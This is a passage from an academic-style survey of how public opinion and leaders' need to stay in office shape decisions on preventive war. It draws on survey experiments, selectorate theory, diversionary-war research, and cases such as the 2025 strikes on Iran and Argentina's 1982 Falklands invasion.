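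Researchers who repeated the Tomz and Weeks experiment in Israel found that voters there were also reluctant to attack democracies. In a more unusual experiment, reported in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2020) presented members of the Israeli parliament with a crisis and randomly varied what they were told about public opinion. The parliamentarians were more willing to use force when the public favored it, and they believed that going against the public would hurt them politically.

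As of October 2026, no survey experiment appears to have tested support for a strike on a data center or other AI facility. The nuclear results may not carry over to AI, because respondents in all these studies already knew what a nuclear weapon does, and the researchers did not have to convince them that the danger was real.

### Polls on the attacks on Iran

After Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 and the American strikes that followed, researchers can compare people's answers to hypothetical questions with their reactions to real events. *Americans Favor Deal with Iran; Willing to Back with Force* (Smeltz and Kafura 2015) reported that nearly six in ten Americans would support airstrikes on Iranian nuclear facilities if Iran violated the agreement then under negotiation. Two thirds supported using American troops to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

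Support was much lower once strikes were a real prospect. A *Washington Post* poll on June 18, 2025, four days before the American strikes, found 25 percent in favor of American airstrikes on Iran, 45 percent opposed and 30 percent unsure. The questions were not identical, since Smeltz and Kafura asked about a clear Iranian violation, whereas the United States had left the agreement in 2018 and Iran had exceeded its limits afterwards. Still, the size of the drop suggests that people support force more readily when it is a distant possibility.

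Many Americans who opposed the strikes still saw Iran as a threat. In a Fox News poll of June 13 to 16, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *American Opinion Toward the 2015 Iran Deal*, 73 percent said that Iran posed a real threat to the United States. Forty-nine percent approved of Israel's strikes and 46 percent disapproved, but 59 percent thought the strikes would make the world more dangerous. At least 8 percent must therefore have approved of the strikes despite expecting them to increase the danger. Approval was higher for Israel's strikes than for American ones, which fits the finding that people do not mind leaving an attack to an ally.

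After the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22, CNN found that 44 percent of Americans approved and 56 percent disapproved. An earlier poll by another pollster had found 25 percent in support and 30 percent unsure. Most of the increase from 25 to 44 percent comes from how the two pollsters handled people without a firm opinion, not from a rally behind the president. Without the unsure respondents, support in the earlier poll was about 36 percent (25 ÷ 70). The increase is then about 8 points, and differences in wording could explain some of that.

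The gap between the parties was far larger than the change in overall public opinion. In the CNN poll, 82 percent of Republicans approved of the strikes and 88 percent of Democrats disapproved. The North Korea experiment had shown a similar divide. A majority of Trump's supporters preferred a strike in every version except the one with a 50 percent chance of success, where 44 percent of them did, compared with 8 percent of other respondents.

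In January 2026, the month before the second round of attacks began, YouGov's *Iran* (2026) asked Americans how involved their country should be in foreign affairs in general. Only 7 percent wanted extensive involvement, 26 percent wanted as little as possible, and 51 percent were in between. The February attack was therefore not a response to broad public demand for intervention. All of these polls predate the attack, so they can't show how opinion changed during the war. In earlier American wars, support tended to rise at the start and fall as casualties mounted and confidence in victory declined.

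### How far to trust the answers

Survey respondents can endorse a strike without consequences, and Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that experiments like these use invented scenarios without real political stakes. Their own experiment, run before the 2016 presidential election, used statements that Donald Trump had actually made about nuclear weapons. The gap between the 2015 and 2025 Iran polls supports their concern about how much force people say they would accept. The concern matters less for comparisons between groups in an experiment, because every group answers an equally hypothetical question. The drop from 41 to 23 percent is therefore more trustworthy than either figure alone.

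The stories given to respondents also leave out relevant information. 38 North's *A US Preventive Strike Against North Korea* (2019) criticizes the North Korea survey for saying too little about diplomacy and deterrence. One supporter of the strike thought the choice was between a 10 percent chance of retaliation now and a certain attack later. A similar belief makes preventive war attractive to leaders, and the wording of the story may have helped to create it here. But 63 percent of respondents said the threat of American retaliation could deter Kim Jong Un from using nuclear weapons, so most had not accepted that war was coming. *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians* (2019), a critical commentary on the Iran and North Korea studies, points out that the strike would violate the UN Charter. Legal arguments would be part of a real debate, and the results from Brazil and China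 suggest that they could affect support.

Voters may also take their opinions from party leaders, in which case public opinion can't restrain those leaders very much. Haworth and her co-authors tested part of this by asking respondents whether they preferred the strike and whether they would approve if the president ordered it anyway. For the nuclear strike that would kill 15,000 people, 33 percent preferred it but 50 percent would approve, so about one in six would accept a decision they would not have made themselves. Republicans may support preventive strikes because they are more hawkish or because a Republican president is ordering them. A survey conducted only under Trump can't distinguish between these explanations for the partisan gap. Researchers would have to ask voters the same question under presidents of both parties.

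Leaders can also act before many people have formed an opinion. Only nine days passed between Israel's first strikes in June 2025 and the American ones, and nearly a third of Americans were still undecided four days before the American strikes. In such cases, public opinion can influence the decision only if the leader anticipates it, for example because he expects voters to judge the war at an election such as the congressional midterms of November 2026. The experiment with Israeli parliamentarians indicates that politicians think ahead in this way. Smetana and Vranka ran a similar experiment on British parliamentarians and on British and American government employees, and found that public preferences can influence officials' willingness to support the use of nuclear weapons. Participants in both experiments were told what the public wanted, whereas a leader planning a surprise attack has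 to guess, and he may expect success to win over undecided people.

### Do voters object to prevention or to its costs?

Objections to prevention itself seem to explain only a minority of the opposition to a strike in the North Korea experiment. When North Korea had attacked first, so that a strike would no longer be preventive, support rose only from 41 to 52 percent. Nearly half of respondents still did not want a massive strike after the death of 46 sailors, so their main objection must have been to something else, most likely war with a nuclear-armed country. Who started the fighting seems to have been decisive for about one American in nine. Even this may overstate the role of principle, since an attack on a ship also makes North Korea look more dangerous.

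A lower chance of success reduced support by 18 points, more than the attack on the ship added. Voters therefore seem to judge a preventive strike much like any other use of force, by whether they expect it to work and how threatening the target appears. A minority objects on principle, and the Tomz and Weeks results suggest that moral objections are stronger when the target is a democracy. This restraint is weaker than the one Schweller described and fits the narrower claim that democracies hold back only against strong opponents.

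## How the need to stay in office changes a leader's calculation

If voters judge a preventive strike mainly by whether it works, a leader who depends on them has a personal reason to avoid wars he might lose. Selectorate theory is the best-known attempt to explain why other leaders may lack that reason. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues applied it to war in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999) and developed it further in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

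### Coalition size and the price of defeat

Every leader needs a winning coalition to stay in office and can reward it in two ways. Private benefits, such as money, jobs and contracts, go only to coalition members, while public goods, such as security from foreign attack, reach everyone. As the coalition grows, each member's share of the private benefits shrinks, but what each member gets from a public good does not.

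Suppose a leader divides 100 units of benefits equally among his supporters, and each supporter loses 1 unit if the war is lost. In a coalition of 10, each supporter receives 10 units, is still 9 ahead after a defeat, and stays loyal. In a coalition of 1,000, each receives 0.1, ends up 0.9 behind after a defeat, and deserts to a challenger. Supporters break even after a defeat when the coalition has 100 members.

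Supporters in a small coalition also have more to fear from a change of leader. According to a review of the 2003 book for the Independent Institute, an American think tank, a person is more likely to belong to a coalition that is large relative to the selectorate. If a new leader needs 10 people out of a selectorate of 1,000, a randomly chosen deserter has a 1 percent chance of a place. If he needs 1,000 out of 2,000, the chance is 50 percent. Autocrats also stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders, according to the review.

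Now let both leaders consider a war. Victory is worth 10 to each of them, defeat costs each 10, and office is worth 30. The leader with the small coalition keeps his office either way, so he attacks if his chance of winning, p, satisfies

10p > 10(1 − p), or p > 0.5.

The leader with the large coalition also loses his office if he is defeated. He attacks only if

10p > 40(1 − p), or p > 0.8.

The theory's first prediction about war, from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, is that democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win, because defeat is more likely to cost them their jobs than it is for autocrats. This assumes that a leader who keeps the peace will stay in office. A leader who expects to lose office anyway has less to lose by gambling on war.

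The other prediction is that large-coalition leaders put more effort into the wars they fight. Suppose each leader has 100 and can spend 20 of it on extra forces that raise the chance of winning by 0.3, and each supporter loses 1 if the war is lost. In the coalition of 10, the spending cuts each supporter's share from 10 to 8. Supporters would rather keep the money, because they give up 2 to reduce their expected loss by only 0.3. In the coalition of 1,000, each share falls from 0.1 to 0.08, so a supporter gives up 0.02 for the same 0.3 reduction. Their leader therefore spends the money, which makes him more likely to stay in office.

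### Weak and strong rising states

The example implies that both leaders would launch a preventive war against a rising state while they still had a 90 percent chance of winning. If the chance were 60 percent, only the small-coalition leader would attack. This result fits the narrower version of Schweller's claim without assuming any moral objection to striking first.

The need to stay in office also affects timing. If the chance of winning is falling from 0.9 to 0.7, a large-coalition leader will soon lose the option of attacking, while a small-coalition leader will keep it. The large-coalition leader has to attack early or not at all, which strengthens his incentive to strike a nuclear program before it produces a weapon.

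Extra effort complicates the prediction for strong targets, because spending 20 on the war would raise a 60 percent chance of winning to 90 percent, above the large-coalition leader's threshold. But mobilization takes time and is hard to hide, and a preventive attack often depends on surprise. Extra effort should therefore matter more in a long war than in a raid on a reactor.

The theorists later tested their predictions on up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. Leaders with large coalitions were more selective than others about fighting wars when the odds were not overwhelming. They were also selective, though less so, about disputes short of war. Leaders with small coalitions were not selective in this way about either. If this is right, a democratic leader should accept worse odds for a limited strike than for an invasion, provided he expects the strike to stay limited.

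Tangerås (2009), in *Democracy, Autocracy and the Likelihood of International Conflict*, reached similar conclusions with a different model, in which voters can credibly punish a leader for a bad outcome but an autocrat's subjects cannot. Democratic leaders again choose their wars more carefully and win more of those they start. The model also implies that war is most likely between two autocracies and less likely between an autocracy and a democracy. But Fearon (2008), in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies*, notes that most studies find mixed pairs at least as prone to conflict as pairs of autocracies.

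### Objections to the theory and its tests

Fearon also identifies two assumptions behind the selectorate results. One is that supporters who replace a leader escape the consequences of the war he fought. In the example, the supporter deserts because he has lost 1 and received only 0.1. But changing leaders after the war will not bring back what he lost. If he looked only to the future, he would ignore the defeat and support whichever leader would give him more. The theory can still hold if supporters take defeat as evidence of incompetence, or if they make a policy of punishing failure so that future leaders are careful. Both seem plausible, but neither is part of the argument about dividing 100 among supporters.

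The other assumption is that members of the winning coalition cannot take a disproportionate share of the gains from war. In a war of conquest they often can, for example by seizing land or oil fields, which gives a small coalition more reason to fight. The assumption is more plausible for preventive war, because the main benefit is keeping a rival from becoming more powerful, and that is hard to reserve for a few supporters.

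*The Logic of Political Survival* claims that most of democracy's effects are effects of coalition size. This is difficult to test because democracy and coalition size are correlated, and the standard measure of coalition size uses some of the same information about elections and the recruitment of leaders as the Polity democracy score. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors tried to separate the two effects by taking a country's democracy score, removing the part that coalition size could predict, and controlling for what was left.

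Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that controlling only for the part of democracy that coalition size cannot predict biases the results. Suppose countries with large coalitions also have a free press, and the free press alone improves public services. Removing the part of democracy that coalition size can predict also removes most of the information about the press. Researchers would then wrongly attribute the improvement to coalition size, just as they would if they had not controlled for democracy.

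Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*. They accepted the criticism of the procedure but not the conclusion that coalition size fails to predict public goods and private benefits. They ran new tests without the procedure and controlled for other elements of democracy. Even if these tests succeed, they support only the theory's premises about how leaders reward their followers. They do not show whether coalition size affects the choice of war, and a general measure of democracy might predict that choice equally well.

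### Political bias

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, set aside how a leader keeps his coalition and ask only how his stakes in a war differ from his country's. They define political bias, B, as the share of the gains from war that goes to the person who decides, divided by his share of what is at risk. An unbiased leader has a B of 1. He may own much more than an ordinary citizen, but he sees the same ratio of gains to losses as the country does. Without a settlement, a leader chooses war if

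B × the country's expected gains > the country's expected losses.

Jackson and Morelli's basic model has no rising state, but the test also works for the earlier two-period example if one measures gains and losses against the 140 that the declining country would get from peace. Victory would bring it 200, a gain of 60, with probability 0.75. Defeat would cost it the 140, with probability 0.25, and the war itself costs 15. The expected gains are

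0.75 × 60 = 45,

and the expected losses are

0.25 × 140 + 15 = 50.

An unbiased leader keeps the peace because the country's expected gains from attacking, 45, are less than its expected losses, 50. The leader who bears only 5 of the 15 in costs has expected losses of 35 + 5 = 40. His ratio of gains to losses is 45/40, compared with 45/50 for the country, so his political bias is 50/40 = 1.25. He attacks because 1.25 × 45 is more than 50. Any bias above 50/45, or about 1.11, would be enough to make him attack.

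A leader's bias can also fall below 1, as in Jackson and Morelli's example of a politician who will lose office if he loses the war. Suppose a leader bears all the costs and would suffer a personal penalty of 30 if defeated. His expected losses rise by 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 to 57.5, so his bias is about 0.87. In the version of the example with a steeper decline, where peace is worth only 130, the country would gain 5 by attacking, but this leader would still refuse. Accountability can therefore stop a preventive war that would benefit the country, as well as one that would benefit only its leader.

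Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased leaders never fight if they can make transfers to each other and the recipient can commit to peace. They suggest this explains why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming democratic leaders are less biased on average. But preventive wars arise because a state cannot make such a commitment. Without that commitment, even unbiased leaders may fight, depending on how much a transfer changes the odds of winning.

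A concession can fail to prevent war if it makes the recipient stronger. In a hypothetical example, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an equal chance of winning, and one has a leader with a bias of 4 toward war. The other country would pay up to 10 to avoid war, which would buy peace under an enforceable treaty. Without a treaty, paying 10 raises the recipient's chance of winning to three quarters, and it attacks anyway. A payment of 8 that barely changes the odds does preserve peace. A government facing a hawkish rival therefore has reason to prefer concessions that add little to the rival's military strength.

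Voters may even want a biased leader. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a country with a hawkish leader extracts a payment of 10 from a country with an unbiased one, but two countries with hawkish leaders go to war. Citizens who want only the payment may choose a leader more willing to fight than they are. If they misjudge the other country, they get a war they did not want. This weakens the link between democracy and low bias, because voters in free elections may deliberately choose hawkish leaders.

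### What losing office means for the leader

Selectorate theory attributes democratic leaders' caution about war to the danger of losing office after a defeat. Debs and Goemans (2010) give almost the opposite explanation in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*. They argue that a war's outcome affects democratic leaders' hold on office relatively little, and that these leaders also fare better after they leave. In their model, both conditions make a leader more willing to offer the concessions that avoid war.

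Suppose a settlement is worth 25 units more to a leader than war, apart from his own fate, but makes him 20 percentage points more likely to lose office. If he counts losing office as a loss of 50, settling adds 10 to his expected personal loss, which is less than the 25 he gains, so he settles. If losing office would mean prison or death, which he counts as a loss of 200, settling adds 40, which is more than he gains, so he fights.

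This can be consistent with the evidence Levy reports that democratic leaders are more likely than autocrats to lose office after a lost war, because democratic leaders often lose office whatever happens. For example, if a democratic leader's risk of removal were 40 percent after victory and 55 percent after defeat, and an autocrat's were 5 and 35 percent, the democratic leader would be more likely to lose office after a defeat. But losing rather than winning would raise his risk by only 15 points, compared with 30 for the autocrat.

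In selectorate theory, an autocrat starts a preventive war despite poor odds because defeat is unlikely to remove him. In Debs and Goemans's account, he has much to lose from defeat, but he may also fear the concessions that a stronger rival will demand later. If those concessions could cost him his office and perhaps his life, he has a reason to fight now, which a democratic leader facing a comfortable retirement lacks. Debs and Goemans report that their theory successfully predicts differences in war involvement among autocracies, which a simple division between democracies and autocracies can't do.

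Responsibility for starting the war may also matter. *Peace at What Price?* finds that leaders who fail to win a war are significantly more likely to be punished at home if the public can credibly link them to the decision to enter it, which it cannot do with, for example, a successor who inherited the war. A leader who starts a preventive war cannot blame an enemy attack, so he bears the full risk of punishment.

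### Why limited democracies may be the most aggressive

The models so far suggest that war becomes less likely as a country becomes more democratic. However, Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström (2011) argue in *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* that partly democratic countries are the most aggressive.

In one model, citizens are divided into hawks, who always want aggression; doves, who never do; and a middle group, who want to be peaceful toward a peaceful country and aggressive toward an aggressive one. The median citizen belongs to the middle group. After both leaders act, citizens support their own leader only if they would have made the same choice given what the other country did.

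In a full democracy, the leader needs the median citizen's support, so he loses office if he attacks a peaceful country or stays peaceful when the other country is aggressive. A dictator keeps office in either case. In a limited democracy, there are enough hawks to keep the leader in power on their own, so he can attack a peaceful country without losing office, but he loses it if he fails to stand up to an aggressive one.

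Each leader chooses aggression if its cost to him is below a certain limit. Let q be the chance that the other country is aggressive, μ the gain from attacking a peaceful country, d the loss from staying peaceful when attacked, and R the value of office. The limits are

dictator: μ + q(d − μ)

limited democracy: μ + q(d − μ) + qR

full democracy: μ + q(d − μ) + qR − (1 − q)R.

With μ = 2, d = 6 and R = 1, for example, they are as follows.

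| Regime | Limit if q = 0.2 | Limit if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Limited democracy | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Full democracy | 2.2 | 5.8 |

When the other country is probably peaceful, the limited democracy is the most aggressive of the three regimes and the full democracy is the least. When the threat is high, the limited democracy is still the most aggressive, but the full democracy is more aggressive than the dictatorship. Each leader also becomes more aggressive when he expects aggression from the other, so fear spreads between the countries.

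In this model, starting a preventive war against a country that is still peaceful hurts a leader politically only in a full democracy. Even there, it doesn't hurt the leader if the public comes to see the target as already hostile, as many Americans saw Iraq in 2003.

Baliga and colleagues tested the model on militarized disputes between 1816 and 2000. They counted countries with Polity scores from −3 to 3 as limited democracies, those with lower scores as dictatorships and those with higher scores as full democracies. Britain was a limited democracy by this rule until 1879, and the United States would be one now, with its current score of 0. Their main analysis covers 40,786 yearly observations of pairs of countries that had at least one dispute during the period. They compared each pair with itself as its regimes changed, which removes the effect of fixed conditions such as geography.

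Pairs of limited democracies were the most likely to have a dispute, and pairs of full democracies the least. When two limited democracies became dictatorships, the estimated likelihood of a dispute fell by about 35 percent in one statistical model and 59 percent in another. About 30 percent of the predicted probabilities in the first model were negative, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. In the same model, when a dictatorship becomes a full democracy, its estimated risk of conflict falls by about 90 percent with another full democracy but by only about 12 percent with a dictatorship.

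The ranking held up when the researchers tried 24 other definitions of a limited democracy, although some of the differences were no longer statistically significant. The evidence for it is much weaker after 1945. Limited democracies still had the highest estimated risk, but it differed significantly only from the risk for pairs of full democracies, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. The postwar data therefore give little reason to think that limited democracies are more aggressive than dictatorships. The pattern reappears from 1985 to 2000, a short period that includes the wars that followed the breakup of Yugoslavia.

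The data fit the idea that leaders in limited democracies fear looking weak. But the data do not show which country started a dispute, so they can't establish that such leaders attack first.

### Two leaders and their wars

Saddam Hussein's attack on Iran in September 1980 was at least partly preventive. He feared that Iran's new revolutionary government would stir up Iraq's Shia majority, and the revolution had left the Iranian army in disarray. He also wanted full control of the Shatt al-Arab waterway and a larger role in the region. The war lasted eight years, killed hundreds of thousands of people and gained Iraq almost nothing, but Saddam remained in power until the American invasion of 2003.

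Selectorate theory would predict this for a leader who depended on relatives, senior party members and security officers. But the case does not show that private benefits kept them loyal. Saddam had executed leading members of his own party in 1979, and an official who considered deserting him had to fear for his life as well as his income. In the example with a coalition of 10, such a threat would keep supporters loyal even if their share of the 100 were very small.

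Katsura Tarō, Japan's prime minister during the war with Russia, lost office even though Japan won. The war achieved its main preventive aim by stopping Russia's advance in Korea and southern Manchuria. But the peace treaty of September 1905 gave Japan no indemnity for the war's heavy costs, and riots broke out in Tokyo. Katsura resigned in January 1906.

A simple version of selectorate theory has trouble explaining Katsura's fall. A small group of elder statesmen chose Japan's prime ministers, so even a defeat should have been survivable. The model of limited democracy explains his fall better, since the protesters were hawks who thought he had settled for too little. But neither explanation is complete, because his resignation was partly a bargain. During the war, he had secretly promised the premiership to the leader of the largest party in parliament in return for the party's support.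 He returned as prime minister in 1908, which suggests that losing office had not been very dangerous for him.

A war's result may also become clear too late to affect whether a leader stays in office. American voters re-elected George W. Bush in November 2004, about twenty months after the invasion of Iraq, while they were still divided over whether the war had been a mistake. A democratic leader who expects early success and an election soon afterward may therefore be less cautious than the theory predicts, even if the war is likely to go badly later.

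## Diversionary war and gambling for resurrection

In the selectorate example, a leader who kept the peace was certain to stay in office. Many leaders aren't so secure. An unpopular president may expect to lose the next election, and a general who took power in a coup may expect another officer to overthrow him.

Political scientists have described two ways in which domestic trouble can lead to war. In a diversionary war, a leader starts a conflict to draw attention away from it or to rally support. In gambling for resurrection, a leader who is likely to lose office chooses a risky war because only a success could keep him in power.

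A leader who uses conflict as a diversion benefits from the conflict itself. Levy notes in *Domestic Politics and War* that American presidents gain support immediately after using force, whether or not the action was wise or successful. A leader who wants only this rally should therefore look for a short confrontation with few losses against an unpopular enemy, and he may not need a war at all. A leader gambling for resurrection needs a victory big enough to change his prospects, so he will accept bad odds and heavy losses. Neither motive requires the target to be growing stronger. Preventive war, by contrast, is a response to a shift in power, and a leader who is secure at home can have as strong a reason to start one as an insecure leader.

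### Why a failing leader accepts bad odds

Suppose a leader has a 0.2 chance of staying in office if he keeps the peace. He could start a war that he has a 0.4 chance of winning, and he will stay in office only if he wins. Victory is worth 50 to the country and defeat costs it 100, so the expected value of the war to the country is

0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 100 = −40.

But the war doubles the leader's chance of staying in office, so he fights if he cares about nothing else. War would cut another leader's chance from 0.9 to 0.4, so he keeps the peace, even though the two leaders agree about the odds and the harm to the country.

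Most leaders presumably also care about their country. If the first leader feels the full expected loss of 40, he must value office at more than 200 for an extra 0.2 chance of keeping it to make up for the loss. If he feels only a tenth of the loss, the threshold falls to 20.

Insecurity can also remove the caution that selectorate theory expects of democratic leaders. The large-coalition leader in the previous section, for whom office was worth 30, needed a better than 80 percent chance of winning. If he had only a 0.2 chance of surviving in peacetime and victory would guarantee his office, he would attack if

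50p − 10 > 30 × 0.2, or p > 0.32.

This is lower than the 50 percent that the leader with a small coalition required.

Voters may encourage such gambles by trying to control their leaders. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyze foreign intervention as a problem of voters controlling a leader who knows much more than they do. Because voters can't easily tell whether a war was a reasonable risk, they judge it by its result. The threat of removal for failure discourages leaders from starting reckless wars, but it also gives a leader whose war is going badly a reason to continue it.

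For example, suppose that if a country settles now, it will lose 30 and its leader will lose office. If it fights on, it has a 0.2 chance of winning and gaining 50 and a 0.8 chance of being defeated and losing 100, for an expected loss of 70. The country should settle, but the leader prefers to fight on because that gives him a 0.2 chance of keeping his office. Voters could promise to forgive leaders who settle, but they would then be less able to deter leaders from starting such wars.

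Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) considers how defeat in war affects leaders personally. After a moderate defeat, a democratic leader may lose his job but can usually go home safely, while a highly repressive dictator can often stay in power. Goemans argues that leaders of regimes in between, which exclude many people from politics but cannot fully suppress them, may face exile, prison or death even after a moderate defeat. A disastrous defeat would hardly be worse for them personally, so they have little reason to settle. Goemans used this argument to explain why Germany's leaders held out for large gains in the First World War even as their prospects worsened. They believed that only such gains would satisfy a population that had sacrificed so much and might otherwise demand political reform.

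Goemans's theory is mainly about how wars end, but it also bears on whether a preventive strike leads to war. If a strike fails to destroy its target, a leader who expects severe punishment for failure has a reason to escalate.

### Coups and elections

The gamble makes sense only if victory would help the leader stay in office, but voters often remove leaders who have just won a war. The British voted out Winston Churchill in July 1945, and Americans voted out George H. W. Bush the year after the Gulf War. In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans (2011) therefore distinguish the risk of regular removal, for example through an election, from the risk of forcible removal through a coup or revolution.

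War may offer better protection against a coup than against an election. A leader can send officers he distrusts to the front, use the emergency to arrest rivals and gain the army's loyalty through a victory. A leader facing a coup also has more to fear from losing power than one facing an election. Only about 8 percent of leaders who lose office regularly suffer exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those who lose it irregularly.

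Suppose two leaders both have a 0.2 chance of surviving in peacetime and a 0.4 chance of winning a war. The first faces an election. Victory would raise his chance of survival only to 0.3, and defeat would lower it to 0.1, so war gives him

0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.18,

which is slightly worse than peace. The second faces a coup, and victory would raise his chance to 0.8. If defeat again leaves him with 0.1, war gives him

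0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.38.

He fights, although both leaders were equally insecure to begin with.

Chiozza and Goemans tested their theory on more than 80 years of international conflict and studied the leaders of Central American countries from 1848 to 1918. They found that leaders became more likely to start a conflict as their risk of forcible removal rose, but not as their risk of regular removal rose. Researchers have to estimate a leader's risk of a coup from conditions in the country because they can't observe it directly, and some of those conditions may cause conflict in other ways. Even so, the result suggests that an unpopular president in an established democracy is unlikely to gamble on war. An elected leader who expects to go to prison after leaving office may be more like a leader who fears a coup.

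### The mixed evidence for diversion

The theory of diversionary war borrows from sociology. Georg Simmel argued that conflict with outsiders makes a group more united. Lewis Coser added that this happens only if the group already has some unity and its members believe the enemy threatens all of them. Otherwise, a foreign conflict can divide the group further.

When Levy reviewed the research in 1988, most statistical studies had found no relationship between unrest at home and conflict abroad. A few that accounted for other factors, such as regime type, had found a weak positive one. Historians had nevertheless attributed many individual wars to diversion. A favorite example was the Russian interior minister who, before the war with Japan, reportedly wanted "a short victorious war" to hold off revolution.

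Levy attributed this disagreement largely to flaws in the statistical studies. Most of them covered only 1955 to 1960, which was an unusually peaceful period. They also measured only whether unrest and conflict occurred together. Such a correlation can't show whether a leader started a conflict because of unrest, the conflict caused the unrest, or a foreign rival attacked because unrest had weakened the country. The studies also generally ignored Coser's conditions. If moderate unrest encourages leaders to start conflicts but severe unrest makes them too afraid of the consequences, as the historian Arno Mayer suggested, the two effects could cancel out in the data.

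Levy tentatively concluded that the relationship was stronger than the statistics implied. His criticisms are convincing, but they don't prove the historians right. A historian who studies the origins of a war can nearly always find domestic trouble beforehand, and can easily overlook leaders who had similar trouble but kept the peace.

Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, describes the statistical results of the previous two decades as mixed and often contradictory. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *Avoiding Diversionary Targets*, criticize most of these studies for using data on countries when the theory is about leaders who fear losing office. They also point out that almost none of the studies allowed for the possibility that conflict affects a leader's hold on office as well as the reverse. When Chiozza and Goemans did allow for this, in *Peace Through Insecurity*, they found that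 leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start a crisis, the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts. This finding may differ from the result of their later book because the earlier work did not separate coups from elections.

Foreign rivals can also see that a leader is in trouble, and they may avoid giving him an excuse to fight. Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to become targets. Such caution could hide a diversionary motive. Suppose that secure leaders have 100 quarrels with their neighbors and turn 10 percent of them into armed conflicts. Insecure leaders turn 20 percent of their quarrels into armed conflicts, but their neighbors are careful and get into only 50 quarrels with them. Each group then has 10 conflicts, so a researcher who only counted conflicts would conclude that insecurity makes no difference.

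The same caution could delay a preventive war. A rising state that faces a desperate leader has reason to slow its weapons program, or hide it better, until he leaves office. But unrest can also tempt a rival to attack while the country is weak, as when Iraq invaded Iran in 1980.

### Argentina and the Falkland Islands

The standard example of a diversionary war is Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands from Britain in April 1982. Argentines overwhelmingly regarded the islands, which they call the Malvinas, as their own. Argentina's military junta faced a deep recession and inflation of more than 100 percent. On March 30, police in Buenos Aires broke up a large union demonstration. Argentine troops landed on the islands three days later, and cheering crowds filled the square in front of the presidential palace.

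However, by January the junta had begun planning an invasion for later in the year. On March 19, Argentine scrap-metal workers landed on South Georgia, a British island to the east, and raised their country's flag. Britain sent a patrol ship with marines to remove them. The junta then feared that Britain would reinforce the Falklands, and on March 26 it decided to invade right away. The demonstration four days later can't have caused this decision, although the junta already knew that its rule was unpopular.

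Waiting would have helped Argentina militarily. Britain was planning to withdraw the patrol ship and sell an aircraft carrier, and France had delivered only five of the 14 missile-carrying jets Argentina had ordered. A junta that cared only about the islands might have let the incident pass and attacked later. But it might also have attacked immediately if it believed the incident would lead Britain to keep a larger force there permanently. The timing therefore fits both a need for quick popularity and a fear of losing the chance to take the islands.

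Scholars disagree about which motive mattered more. Oakes, in *Diversionary War and Argentina's Invasion of the Falkland Islands* (2006), treats the invasion as diversionary. Fravel tested diversionary theory on this invasion and Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus because the theory should explain both easily. He found little evidence of diversion in either and concluded that the theory may not explain many other wars. Schenoni, Braniff and Battaglino, in *Was the Malvinas/Falklands a Diversionary War?* (2019), reinterpret the invasion as a response to Argentina's decline. They draw on prospect theory, a psychological theory of risky choice. On this view, leaders who believe their country is declining may accept a dangerous gamble even if they have no need to distract anyone.

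When the junta landed troops, it expected Britain to protest and then negotiate, and it planned to leave only a small garrison on the islands. It did not see the landing as a desperate gamble. Once a British fleet was on its way, the junta had to choose between withdrawing and fighting a much stronger navy. Withdrawal was politically dangerous because crowds had welcomed the invasion. Gambling for resurrection therefore explains the decision to stay and fight better than it explains the landing. Argentina surrendered on June 14. Galtieri, the general who led the junta, lost the presidency within days, and a military court later sentenced him to prison for his conduct of the war.

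Rivalries within the regime may have mattered as much as public unrest. Galtieri had taken the presidency from another general in December 1981 with the support of Admiral Jorge Anaya, the navy's commander, who had long wanted to retake the islands. Levy suggests that a faction may seek a foreign confrontation to gain power over its rivals, citing Russian courtiers who promoted expansion in Korea to weaken the finance minister, Sergei Witte. Data on strikes and demonstrations would not capture such a motive.

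### When domestic trouble advances a preventive attack

Levy also suggests that leaders who face both military decline and divisions at home may be especially willing to gamble on a war that could solve both problems. The leader's own troubles may determine only when such a war starts, while the reason for it lies elsewhere.

In the version of the earlier example with a steeper decline, peace was worth 130 to the country and war 135. Suppose the attack is worth 135 only if the army has another year to prepare, and 132 if it takes place now. A secure leader waits. Another leader will probably lose office before the year is over, but attacking now would raise his chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.4. If office is worth 30 to him, he gains

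0.2 × 30 = 6

from attacking now, which is more than the 3 that his country loses through his haste. Both leaders have a genuine preventive reason for war, and the insecure one simply acts on it too early. In practice, haste can cost much more, because an extra year also gives the rival's program time to fail and the two governments time to reach an agreement.

Researchers can investigate what determined the date of an attack by looking at what changed shortly before the decision. A leader with a preventive motive should respond to news about the target, such as a report that a reactor will start operating within weeks. If estimates of the threat stayed the same while an election or a coup approached, the leader's own position becomes a more likely explanation. This question arises for Menachem Begin, who ordered the 1981 reactor raid three weeks before an election, and for Benjamin Netanyahu,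 who was on trial for corruption when he attacked Iran in 2025.

Military advice can also help reveal a leader's motives. If commanders asked for more time and the leader refused, he was probably not hurrying for military reasons, unless he knew something about the target that they did not. Researchers can also ask whether politicians who would have benefited from the leader's fall also wanted to attack then. Rejected settlements are harder to interpret. A leader who fears a rival's future strength should accept reliable limits on it, even without a victory to celebrate, but he may reject proposed limits because he doubts that the rival will respect them.

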